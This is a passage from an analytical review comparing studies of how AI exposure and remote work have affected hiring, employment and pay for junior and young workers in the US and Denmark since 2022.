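Unlike automation, the pandemic took work away without making anything cheaper to produce, so there were no savings to raise demand for other workers. Automation normally lowers costs and so raises that demand, which the task model calls the productivity effect. A technology shock of the same size should therefore be less harmful to the workers it hits than 2020 was. But much of the loss in 2020 was temporary. The number of people on employers' books fell by only about 11%, around half as much as the number being paid, and firms that reopened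 mostly brought back their old staff. A bank that had replaced its tellers with software would have no reason to recall them. For the same reason, a scheme like Germany's, which keeps people attached to jobs until the work returns, would do less for workers whose tasks had gone for good.

Average pay rose during the pandemic because employers were shedding low-paid workers. It could also rise in an occupation that stopped hiring junior workers because of AI, making the occupation look prosperous. Payroll records that follow the same people over time are therefore a better guide than average pay.

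## Employment and pay in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

Payroll records also give the most detailed account of jobs since ChatGPT's release. The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, the company whose data revealed the job losses of 2020. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and divides occupations into fifths using Eloundou and colleagues' AI index.

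The sample showed no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but the trends differed sharply by age.

### Fewer openings for workers in their early twenties

The table sets the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in each group of occupations at 100 in November 2022.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
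|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The same calculation a year earlier, with data to July 2025, gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

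The 19% is a relative figure. The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 57% of this age group's jobs in 2022, so their decline alone would have cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that loss, and the total fell by 1.9%.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI. Most of those harmed are therefore people who were never hired, and a study of layoffs or pay cuts would miss them.

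Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use the Claude chatbot for the related tasks. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks over to Claude. With other kinds of use held equal, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation above average on this measure of automation. The difference was 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40, but not clearly with growth among young workers.

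The decline for exposed young workers was also steepest in the states that use Claude most per worker, as we would expect if AI were responsible. But the decline was steeper in the West and Northeast than in the South and Midwest, so something else about those regional economies could be behind it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. One reason is that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, when knowledge workers kept their jobs and others lost them. It has since fallen 30 points, 13 of which reversed the pandemic rise, leaving it 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

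The decline is unlikely to be only a return to normal, because it continued for more than three years after late 2022, when the relative position of exposed jobs was back at its old level. This does not rule out other lasting changes that hurt young office workers.

Rising interest rates are one possible explanation for the gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of early studies, cites work showing that advertisements for exposed jobs began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and at about the time rates went up. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates than others, and adjusting for sensitivity left their estimate unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that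 produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Over-hiring by technology companies explains little of the gap, because leaving those companies out barely reduced the estimate.

Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduced the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally statistically significant. In the sample going back to 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

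Which figure is better depends on why education makes a difference. AI may be best at replacing the knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's own effect, and 18 points would be nearer the truth. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and 9 points would be nearer.

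The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

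Some of the disagreement may come from the Census Bureau's revised method of weighting the 2024 survey. Without weights, the survey's gap is about 5 points. Young people may also be finding similar work elsewhere. If a graduate who would once have joined a bank now does office work for a hospital, the job is missing from the bank's payroll but still counted in the national survey. The payroll sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, so 19% is a poor estimate for the whole economy. The evidence for a real decline is strongest in finance, technology and professional services.

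### Jobs where experience protects less

In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the relationship between AI exposure and employment varies with the education of an occupation's workers. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment fell overall, but the size of the decline varied little with exposure to AI. In those where fewer than 30% have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and declined in the most exposed. This gap extended to older workers, up to the age of 30. The researchers conclude that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

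AI-exposed occupations that employ few graduates are mostly clerical and customer service jobs. A software developer with eight years' experience therefore seems safer than a customer service representative with the same amount of experience.

One possible reason is that experience adds more in some jobs than in others. A chatbot can reproduce written knowledge, such as tax rules or a returns policy, more easily than judgement that comes from practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations where practice matters more, even after adjusting for education.

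A February 2026 analysis by the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, measured the value of experience by comparing entry-level and experienced workers' pay in 205 occupations. On average, experience adds more to pay in occupations that are more exposed to AI. Tellers are probably an exception. Their 90/10 pay ratio, a rough guide to the value of experience, is half that of financial analysts, which suggests that a teller's tenth year adds much less to pay than an analyst's. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC article, the Dallas Fed found no direct link between AI exposure and pay in general, but found signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience.

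### Lower pay on the lower rungs

Employers that need less of someone's work can slow pay growth instead of cutting jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs at every age, and young new hires' starting pay was not clearly linked to exposure. For people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. But base pay excludes bonuses, commission, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software development.

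Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found almost the opposite, with falling pay and no detectable loss of jobs. They studied American industries that depend on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. They compared occupations within the same industry using official statistics for 2018 to 2025, and within the same firm using Revelio Labs data, which come from online career profiles and job advertisements and run to June 2026. They controlled for how well each occupation suits remote work, the main rival explanation.

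The estimates compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th. By 2025, real median pay in the official data had fallen 4.9% in the more exposed occupation relative to the less exposed one. By 2026, advertised pay had fallen 8.7% and starting pay 10.8% on the same comparison. Pay for new hires should respond first, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing employees.

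The fall in starting pay was largest for junior positions:

| Rank of the new position | Relative change in starting pay by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Junior | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not statistically significant) |

Junior workers tend to be younger, but many people over 40 hold junior positions. Azar and colleagues found lower pay among juniors in all three of their age groups, with the largest estimated loss among those aged 41 to 70. Among mid-level workers, only those up to 40 clearly lost pay, and senior workers showed no clear loss at any age. Low rank therefore seems to matter more for pay than youth.

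Pay can fall without layoffs if workers have fewer other jobs to go to. Over the same exposure range, the share of workers moving straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the share leaving work altogether barely changed. Phil Camporeale, an investment strategist at JPMorgan, thinks workers in software, publishing, graphic design and call centres have become keener to keep their jobs and less likely to demand the raises they used to get (Axios, *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, 2026).

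Azar and colleagues also estimated how strongly pay affects whether people leave. This is the separation elasticity, the percentage fall in departures when pay rises by 1%. In the most exposed fifth it was about 5.2 before ChatGPT and 2.9 afterwards. In a standard model of employers' bargaining power, the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what the worker earns is

gap, as a share of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × separation elasticity)

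The gap would have grown from about 10% of pay to 17%. Azar and colleagues present this as an illustration, since the formula ignores factors like bargaining and the non-financial benefits of a job. The most exposed workers started from a stronger position, and even after the change they were more responsive to pay than less exposed workers.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Azar and colleagues weighted the official data to make more and less exposed occupations comparable, and estimated an average fall of 4.6% in the years since ChatGPT. Without those weights, the estimated fall over the same exposure range is about 1.3%, and with a different weighting method it is about 6.8%.

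The results by rank also rely on Revelio Labs' estimated salaries, as Zheng and Zhao's did. If Revelio's model misestimated changes in junior pay, the pattern by rank would be wrong. Advertised pay, which doesn't depend on that model, also fell overall. Starting pay fell more for all new positions combined than for any single rank, so part of the overall fall may reflect a changing mix of ranks.

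The real conflict between the two American studies is over starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records of what firms paid, but compared broad groups of workers across the economy. Azar and colleagues made a tighter comparison, within firms, but had less reliable pay data. A modest relative fall in starting pay in exposed office jobs, too small to stand out in broad averages, would be consistent with much of what both studies found.

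### Apollo's estimate for low-paid occupations

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found the steepest link between low pay and harm from AI exposure. Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used difference-in-differences to compare 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index of actual AI use. After 2023, real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The shortfall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while the highest-paid workers had no significant loss.

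Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技. An even split across four pay groups would put fewer than three in each, so the 10.7% figure could depend on one or two occupations whose pay fell for reasons unrelated to AI.

Pay in an occupation can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Real pay for radio announcers and disc jockeys fell by 52% between 2022 and 2024, although their AI exposure is fairly low, according to figures in IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026), a Chinese report on the Apollo study. Real pay fell by between 1.3% and 6.1% in six of the highly exposed occupations, with the largest fall for computer programmers. It rose by 8.4% for personal financial advisers, who have more than a third of their tasks exposed.

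Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, told CNBC that the sample was too small to support a convincing conclusion. He also said that cheaper software could raise demand for other kinds of work, which is the productivity effect in the task model. Part of the gap would then reflect gains for less exposed workers. The same possibility affects every comparison between occupations, including Azar and colleagues' estimates. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group, though he thought evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs was growing.

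Edlich and Slok argue that firms may be keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But according to TNW's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*, Slok concedes that profit margins have not yet risen outside the largest technology companies. Large savings on wages would normally raise margins, unless AI costs or price competition offset them. Emexmag, a trade magazine, notes that Edlich and Slok also accept that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results. Low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, so their slower growth after 2023 could be partly a return to normal.

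Apollo's study is weak evidence that low-paid occupations suffer most. Adding or removing a few occupations could easily change the result by pay level, and no other study here reproduces the 24% figure for service workers.

### Danish workers who use AI and those who don't

All the American estimates above infer the effect of AI from how exposed an occupation is. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they used AI. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of their pay, hours and occupation. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks, customer support staff and teachers.

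One study compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the average effect on earnings, hours and hourly pay was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2% in either direction. The study found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, among daily users, or among people who said AI saved them a lot of time. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found minimal effects.

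Most of these workers negotiate pay every year, and Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so slow pay-setting is not an obvious explanation for why AI use did not raise average earnings. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. AI users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to raise the average.

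Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. Hiring, departures and the wage bill also changed no differently at these workplaces than at others, including for early-career workers.

Comparisons of AI users with non-users provide the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the loss of entry-level jobs, but they can miss effects that reach a whole occupation. If AI cut the going rate for drafting a contract, a legal assistant who never used a chatbot would lose as much pay as a colleague who used one daily, and comparing the two would show no effect. Similarly, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI soon, or because its customers can now do the work themselves with AI. Comparisons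 between occupations pick up these effects.

The Danish records end in December 2024, when the American gap was smaller than it is now and AI systems were much less able to carry out whole tasks on their own. The results are good evidence that using a chatbot did not change people's pay in the first two years, but they don't show what happened afterwards.

### Pay, age or rank

An occupation's average pay is a poor predictor of who has lost out since 2022. Young people are finding fewer openings both in well-paid occupations such as software development and in modestly paid ones such as customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results hardly changed when they left out computing jobs. Apollo's study is the only one in which harm rises steadily as occupations' pay falls, and it includes too few exposed occupations to establish that pattern.

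A worker's rank fits the employment and pay data better than age does. Age fits the employment data well but not the pay data, since juniors over 40 lost at least as much pay as younger ones. Most workers aged 22 to 25 hold junior positions, so a fall in demand for junior work would also look like a fall in demand for young workers. Rank could also explain why experience protects people less in jobs that employ few graduates, where someone may have answered customers' calls for twenty years and still hold a junior position.

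In Azar and colleagues' data, starting pay for senior positions is typically about 2.8 times that for junior ones. So within exposed occupations, the lower-paid workers have lost the most, even though many of these occupations pay well. Senior analysts have so far been largely protected from these losses, but graduates hoping to become analysts have not, and they may have had more trouble finding work since 2022 than people looking for cleaning jobs.

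The evidence that rank explains the fall in employment better than age comes mainly from one study that uses modelled salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort workers in ADP's payroll records by age and occupation but not by rank. The most direct test would be to count older workers in junior jobs separately in payroll data. If their employment in exposed occupations had fallen as much as that of people in their early twenties, rank would be the better explanation.

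## Studies that separate the effect of remote work from that of AI

Since 2022, beginners have lost the most ground in AI-exposed occupations, but many of those occupations can also be done from home. Economists disagree about whether AI or remote work caused the losses. Lambert and Schindler attribute most of the fall in junior hiring to remote work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' losses in AI-exposed occupations barely shrink after adjusting for remote work.

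### How one shock can take the blame for another

In a hypothetical economy with ten occupations of equal size, remote work lowers the junior share, the proportion of new hires who are early in their careers, by 5 percentage points wherever people can work from home. AI has no effect on hiring.

| Type of occupation | Number of occupations | Change in junior share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to both AI and remote work | 4 | −5 points |
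| Exposed to AI only | 1 | 0 |
| Exposed to remote work only | 1 | −5 points |
| Exposed to neither | 4 | 0 |

The junior share fell by 4 points on average in the five AI-exposed occupations and by 1 point in the other five. Remote work caused the whole 3-point difference, but an economist who measured only AI exposure would omit that variable and attribute the difference to AI.

An economist who measured both exposures could compare occupations that differ only in AI exposure. The junior share fell by 5 points in occupations where people can work from home, with or without AI exposure, and did not change in on-site occupations. The economist would correctly estimate that AI had no effect. But the estimate depends on just two of the ten occupations, the ones exposed to only one of the two shocks, and anything unusual about them would distort it.

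Real exposure is a matter of degree, so researchers measure it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely occupations are spread around the average. Financial analysts are about one standard deviation above average in remote-work exposure, and construction carpenters are about one below. With both exposures on this scale, the error follows a simple formula:

AI estimate without remote work = true AI effect + (remote-work effect × correlation between the two exposures)

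Suppose that AI has no effect on the junior share, that remote work cuts it by 2.5 points per standard deviation of exposure, and that the two exposure scores have a correlation of 0.71, as in Lambert and Schindler's data. A study of AI alone would attribute to AI a fall of about 1.8 points (2.5 × 0.71) per standard deviation.

The same error can favour AI. A study that measured only remote work would blame it for some of whatever AI had done.

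### Junior hiring in four countries

Lambert and Schindler used two datasets covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. One contains records of 243 million new hires, which Revelio Labs compiled mostly from LinkedIn profiles. The other contains 407 million online job advertisements from the data company Lightcast.

A hire counts as junior if Revelio Labs places the position in the lowest two of its seven ranks, based on the job title and the person's earlier career. This broad definition covered about 67% of American hires in 2019. The equivalent measure for job advertisements is the share in which employers ask for no more than three years' experience.

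From late 2022, the junior share of hires fell in all four countries, to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Hiring into the lowest rank was 14% to 29% lower in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, depending on the country, while senior hiring was 5% to 21% higher.

To find the cause, Lambert and Schindler used difference-in-differences. They measured exposure to AI with Eloundou and colleagues' index, and exposure to remote work by the share of each occupation's job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. They compared detailed occupations within the same state or region, and also followed broad occupations within individual firms. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 for each extra standard deviation of exposure.

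| Outcome | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI held equal | AI alone | AI, with remote work held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41* |
| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45* |
| Advertisements asking for up to three years' experience, by state | −1.04 | −1.12 | −0.63 | +0.11* |
| Advertisements asking for up to three years' experience, by firm | −1.29 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.15* |

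An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI look almost equally harmful to junior workers when their effects are estimated separately. When both are estimated together, the remote-work estimates hardly change, but the AI estimates for hiring shrink by about 70%.

The formula for omitted variable bias accounts for why the AI coefficient shrinks when remote work is included. In the state-level hiring data, where occupations with more hires count for more, the correlation between AI exposure and remote work is about 0.66. Multiplying the remote work coefficient of −1.42 by 0.66 and adding the AI coefficient of −0.41 gives −1.35, almost exactly the estimate of −1.34 for AI alone.

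The estimates imply that by 2025 about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from junior to senior, compared with hires of construction carpenters. About one in 33 analyst job ads had raised its requirement above three years' experience.

A small AI effect is still possible. The 95% confidence interval around the state-level estimate of −0.41 runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, so it includes an effect most of the size of the one estimated when AI is considered alone.

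With AI exposure held constant, each standard deviation of remote-work exposure was also associated with an increase of about 6% to 7% in the gap between senior and junior starting pay, as Lambert and Schindler's model of supervision and training predicts. AI exposure did not widen the gap. Azar and colleagues, who also used Revelio Labs' estimated salaries and adjusted for remote work, instead linked AI exposure to lower starting pay for juniors. The two studies chose different industries and measures, so the pay evidence does not settle the question either.

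### How far the answer depends on the measures

Lambert and Schindler repeated their analysis in many ways, and the remote-work estimate held up in nearly all of them. The estimate for hiring was negative and significant in each of the four countries. In the United Kingdom, AI exposure also had a significant separate effect of −0.92 points in the state-level data.

The results for AI are less robust. When Lambert and Schindler dropped office and administrative jobs, the AI estimate for hiring went from −0.41 to −0.88 in the state-level data and from −0.45 to −1.03 in the firm-level data. The new firm-level estimate is clearly significant and almost as large as the remote-work estimate of −1.14 from the same test. Clerical jobs are the main group exposed to AI but not to remote work, so a joint comparison depends heavily on them. Their junior share must have held up better than their AI exposure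 would predict, which explains much of why AI appears to have so little effect.

The choice of remote-work measure also affects the results. Advertisements record what employers did in 2021 and 2022, while Eloundou and colleagues' index records what raters in 2023 thought AI could do, so the advertisements have a built-in advantage in predicting what employers did next. When Lambert and Schindler instead used Dingel and Neiman's classification, which measures potential, as the AI index does, the firm-level hiring estimates were −1.22 for remote work and −1.23 for AI, both significant.

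The AI estimate did not recover in the same way when AI was measured by actual use. It was close to zero when Anthropic's data on Claude conversations replaced the 2023 index and advertisements again measured remote work. Claude's users are a skewed sample, but the result suggests that the gap between potential and practice is only part of the explanation.

Lambert and Schindler also simulated the effect of a noisy AI index. They assumed that AI had cut the junior share by 1.83 points and remote work had no effect, then added random error until noise made up half of the variation in the index. In a typical run, the joint analysis attributed 0.79 points of the decline to remote work and 0.93 to AI. Only 4.8% of runs produced a result as lopsided as the real one, with only remote work significant and its estimate at least three times AI's.

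Random noise is therefore unlikely to have created the whole pattern, but it could have caused over two-fifths of AI's effect to be attributed to remote work. The simulation also does not cover systematic errors. An index from 2023 understates what later systems can do, possibly more in some kinds of work than in others.

### Firms that offered remote work

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that advertised at least one remote or hybrid job in 2021 or 2022 with firms that advertised none, because an occupation's exposure is only a rough indication of what a particular employer did. They matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, based on their mix of occupations, and adjusted for firm size.

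The junior share of hires fell by 1.28 points more at firms that had offered remote work, and by 1.00 points more when the analysis also included both exposure indexes. For advertisements asking for up to three years' experience, the differences were 1.33 and 0.97 points. This comparison of firms is better evidence than an occupational score because it can compare, for example, two banks with similar staff, only one of which let them work from home.

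The advertisements were linked to the hiring records by employer name. About a fifth of the links probably join two different firms, which would tend to make the estimate too small.

A version of the test using occupations within states gave less persuasive evidence. The junior share fell further where more of an occupation's local advertisements offered remote work, by 1.98 points per standard deviation. But that estimate dropped to 0.13 points and was no longer significant after an adjustment for how often the occupation offered remote work overall. Lambert and Schindler expected this because the local and overall measures overlap so closely. Still, it means that local practice adds little to what the occupation alone predicts.

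Lambert and Schindler could not run an equivalent test for AI because they had no record of which firms had adopted it. They say that separating the shocks properly will require such records and a longer period of data. Their conclusion covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on other parts of the labour market.

### Unemployment among young graduates

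Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais reached a similar conclusion from American unemployment figures. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, while among more experienced graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%.

Researchers divided occupations by how easily people can do the work remotely and compared younger with older graduates in each group. In remote-friendly occupations, such as software engineering, young graduates' unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while older graduates' rate fell slightly. In occupations that are harder to do remotely, such as mechanical engineering, the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed.

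Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais attribute the lasting gap in remote-friendly occupations to remote work. They calculate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among all young graduates, because so many of them work in those occupations. Roughly six more of every 1,000 young graduates in the labour force were unemployed than before the pandemic, and by this estimate about four of the six were due to remote work.

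The calculation attributes to remote work the effects of anything else that affected young people in the same occupations, including AI. The three economists respond that unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely, and that the gap between younger and older workers persisted when they held AI exposure constant. But they call the 64% a back-of-the-envelope estimate and do not report how much of it remains after adjusting for AI exposure.

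Official surveys also classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. Graduates who have never had a job have no occupation in the data, so the comparison misses some of the people a fall in entry-level hiring would hurt most.

One reader of their article suggested that experienced workers, who value remote jobs, were crowding out beginners. The economists replied that people rarely switch occupation and that the share of the workforce in remote-friendly occupations has hardly changed. This is evidence against mechanical engineers becoming software engineers, for example, but it does not rule out experienced software engineers applying for vacancies in other cities that would once have gone to a local graduate. In that case, remote work would still be the cause, but through competition for jobs. The three economists instead favour weaker training as the explanation, based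 on their study of one large firm.

### Young workers' jobs in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Dingel and Neiman's classification to separate occupations that can be done remotely from those that can't. In both groups, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the occupations more exposed to AI. Remote work is unlikely to explain this pattern among on-site jobs such as receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. It also does not explain why, among jobs that can be done remotely, young workers did worse in occupations like software development than in ones less exposed to AI, like law.

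They also adjusted their main estimate for remote work in two ways. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. One column uses firms with continuous records from 2018, and the other uses firms with continuous records from 2021.

| What the comparison holds equal | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
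|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the occupation is teleworkable | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity, share of graduates and remote-work advertisements | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Either remote-work adjustment leaves the gap almost unchanged. With all three adjustments, the estimated gap is small and imprecise. In the longer sample, its 95% confidence interval is about −19 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with no AI effect and with one as large as the unadjusted gap.

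Adjusting for education accounts for most of the reduction in the estimate. Also adjusting for remote work and interest rates lowers it by only about one more point.

These estimates concern the number of young workers, and Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of new hires. To make the comparison closer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran Lambert and Schindler's state-level analysis on the American payroll records, with the same two exposure measures. The results were almost a mirror image of the original:

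| Change in the junior share of hires, 2019 to 2025 | AI | Remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Each exposure alone | −1.06 points | −0.32 points (not significant) |
| Both together | −1.52 points | +0.59 points (marginally significant) |

The replication also gives a reason to doubt the AI explanation, because the AI estimate with both exposures included was already −0.64 in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only on 30 November of that year. The estimate was also −0.59 in 2018, which suggests that 2019, the comparison year, was unusually good for juniors in exposed occupations. Measured from 2022, the fall by 2025 is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 when measured from 2019.

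### Young workers in a national survey

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee (November 2026), uses a third source, the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They had three AI models score how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the software that came before ChatGPT to today's AI agents, which carry out whole tasks. They then compared occupations by how much their scores had risen.

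Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which is roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computing job. The same comparison for the years just before ChatGPT showed no significant fall.

The survey has asked about telework since October 2022, so Dominski and colleagues could adjust for how much people in each occupation worked from home. The estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

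| What the comparison holds equal | Change in workers under 30 |
|---|---|
| No measure of remote work | −8.2 |
| Change in the share of workers who telework | −7.6 |
| Share who teleworked at the start of the period | −5.7 |
| Both the starting share and its change | −4.7 (marginally significant) |
| Hours worked remotely | −4.4 (not significant) |

Dominski and colleagues stress that controlling for the change in telework leaves the decline almost unchanged. But this is a weak test of Lambert and Schindler's explanation, because they argue that employers adjusted slowly to a shift that had already happened. Remote work had already spread by 2023 and has changed little since. The starting level of telework is a more relevant control, and including it removes between a third and a half of the estimate. The remaining effect is still sizeable but much less certain.

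Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the estimated decline, although they employ only 13% of young workers. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the decline, while computing jobs, which usually feature in this debate, contribute 2%. The decline was 9.8 log points among young people without a degree and 2.9 among young graduates, though the graduate figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

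About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as nursing, where young people's employment held up well. Growing demand for healthcare could explain some of that share even if AI harmed no one.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Suppose an insurer used to hire 100 claims clerks a year, 70 of them juniors, and now hires 50, of whom 35 are juniors. The junior share is still 70%, so Lambert and Schindler's method would show no effect, but a count of young workers would show a large fall. If employers are cutting clerical hiring at every rank, that would explain why clerical jobs weaken the AI effect in Lambert and Schindler's data but account for much of it in Dominski and colleagues' data.

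Using the junior share cannot be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used it in their replication and still found an effect of AI.

The studies also define "junior" differently, Lambert and Schindler by the rank of the position and Brynjolfsson and colleagues by the worker's age. If employers filled the same junior positions with older people, only the age-based measure would fall. About two-thirds of American hires count as junior by rank, so the two studies cover quite different groups of people.

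The studies also use different data. LinkedIn profiles cover office workers better than other workers, though Revelio Labs tries to correct for this, and the payroll records over-represent large firms. Including other countries does not explain the conflicting results, since Lambert and Schindler's estimates for the United States alone are close to those for all four countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the samples, but say that how "junior" is defined may also contribute.

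Timing helps somewhat to separate the effects of remote work and AI. Junior hiring fell most sharply from late 2022, more than two years after offices closed. Lambert and Schindler attribute the delay to the time firms took to make emergency remote arrangements permanent. They also argue that late 2022 is too early for AI to be the cause, because few firms were using it then.

Since then, home working has been roughly stable while AI has improved and spread, so a loss due to remote work should level off and one due to AI should grow. Young workers' losses have grown. Dominski and colleagues found a decline of 3% to 5% in comparisons ending in 2025 and about 8% in those ending in the first half of 2026. The gap has also widened in payroll records. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so their study could be right about the early years but miss a growing effect of AI, though two quarters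 of data from 2026 are too few to be sure.

The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Schubert and by Deming suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. For example, a bank that sent its analysts home in 2020 had to put its files, meetings and approvals online, where a chatbot can work with them. If the bank then hired fewer junior analysts because the chatbot did their work, remote work would have caused the loss through AI, and no statistical adjustment could neatly divide that loss between the two.

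The difficulty of separating the effects of remote work and AI matters most for Lambert and Schindler's comparison of firms. Employers that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 may also have adopted AI soonest, so part of the extra fall of about one point could be due to AI. However, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in Denmark fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, at least until the end of 2024.

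Lambert and Schindler also tested whether occupations highly exposed to both shocks fared worse than the separate effects would predict, and found that they did not. In three of four analyses the extra effect was close to zero, and in the fourth the losses overlapped, so the combined loss was smaller than predicted.

### Which workers each explanation would hurt

Employers are hiring fewer people without experience as financial analysts, software developers and accountants, jobs that are highly exposed to both remote work and AI. Whichever of the two explains the decline, working in a well-paid profession does not protect beginners. Carpenters and janitors have been largely unaffected by remote work and AI, although most of them earn much less.

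How harm varies with pay depends on its cause. If remote work is mainly responsible, the losses should be concentrated in better-paid occupations, because exposure to remote work rises steeply with pay. Junior tellers and receptionists, who have to be on site, would be fairly safe. If AI is mainly responsible, they should be harmed too, and harm would depend less on an occupation's average pay than on how much of its work is handling information. Dominski and colleagues' results fit the second pattern better, with the largest losses among young people without degrees in office and customer service jobs.

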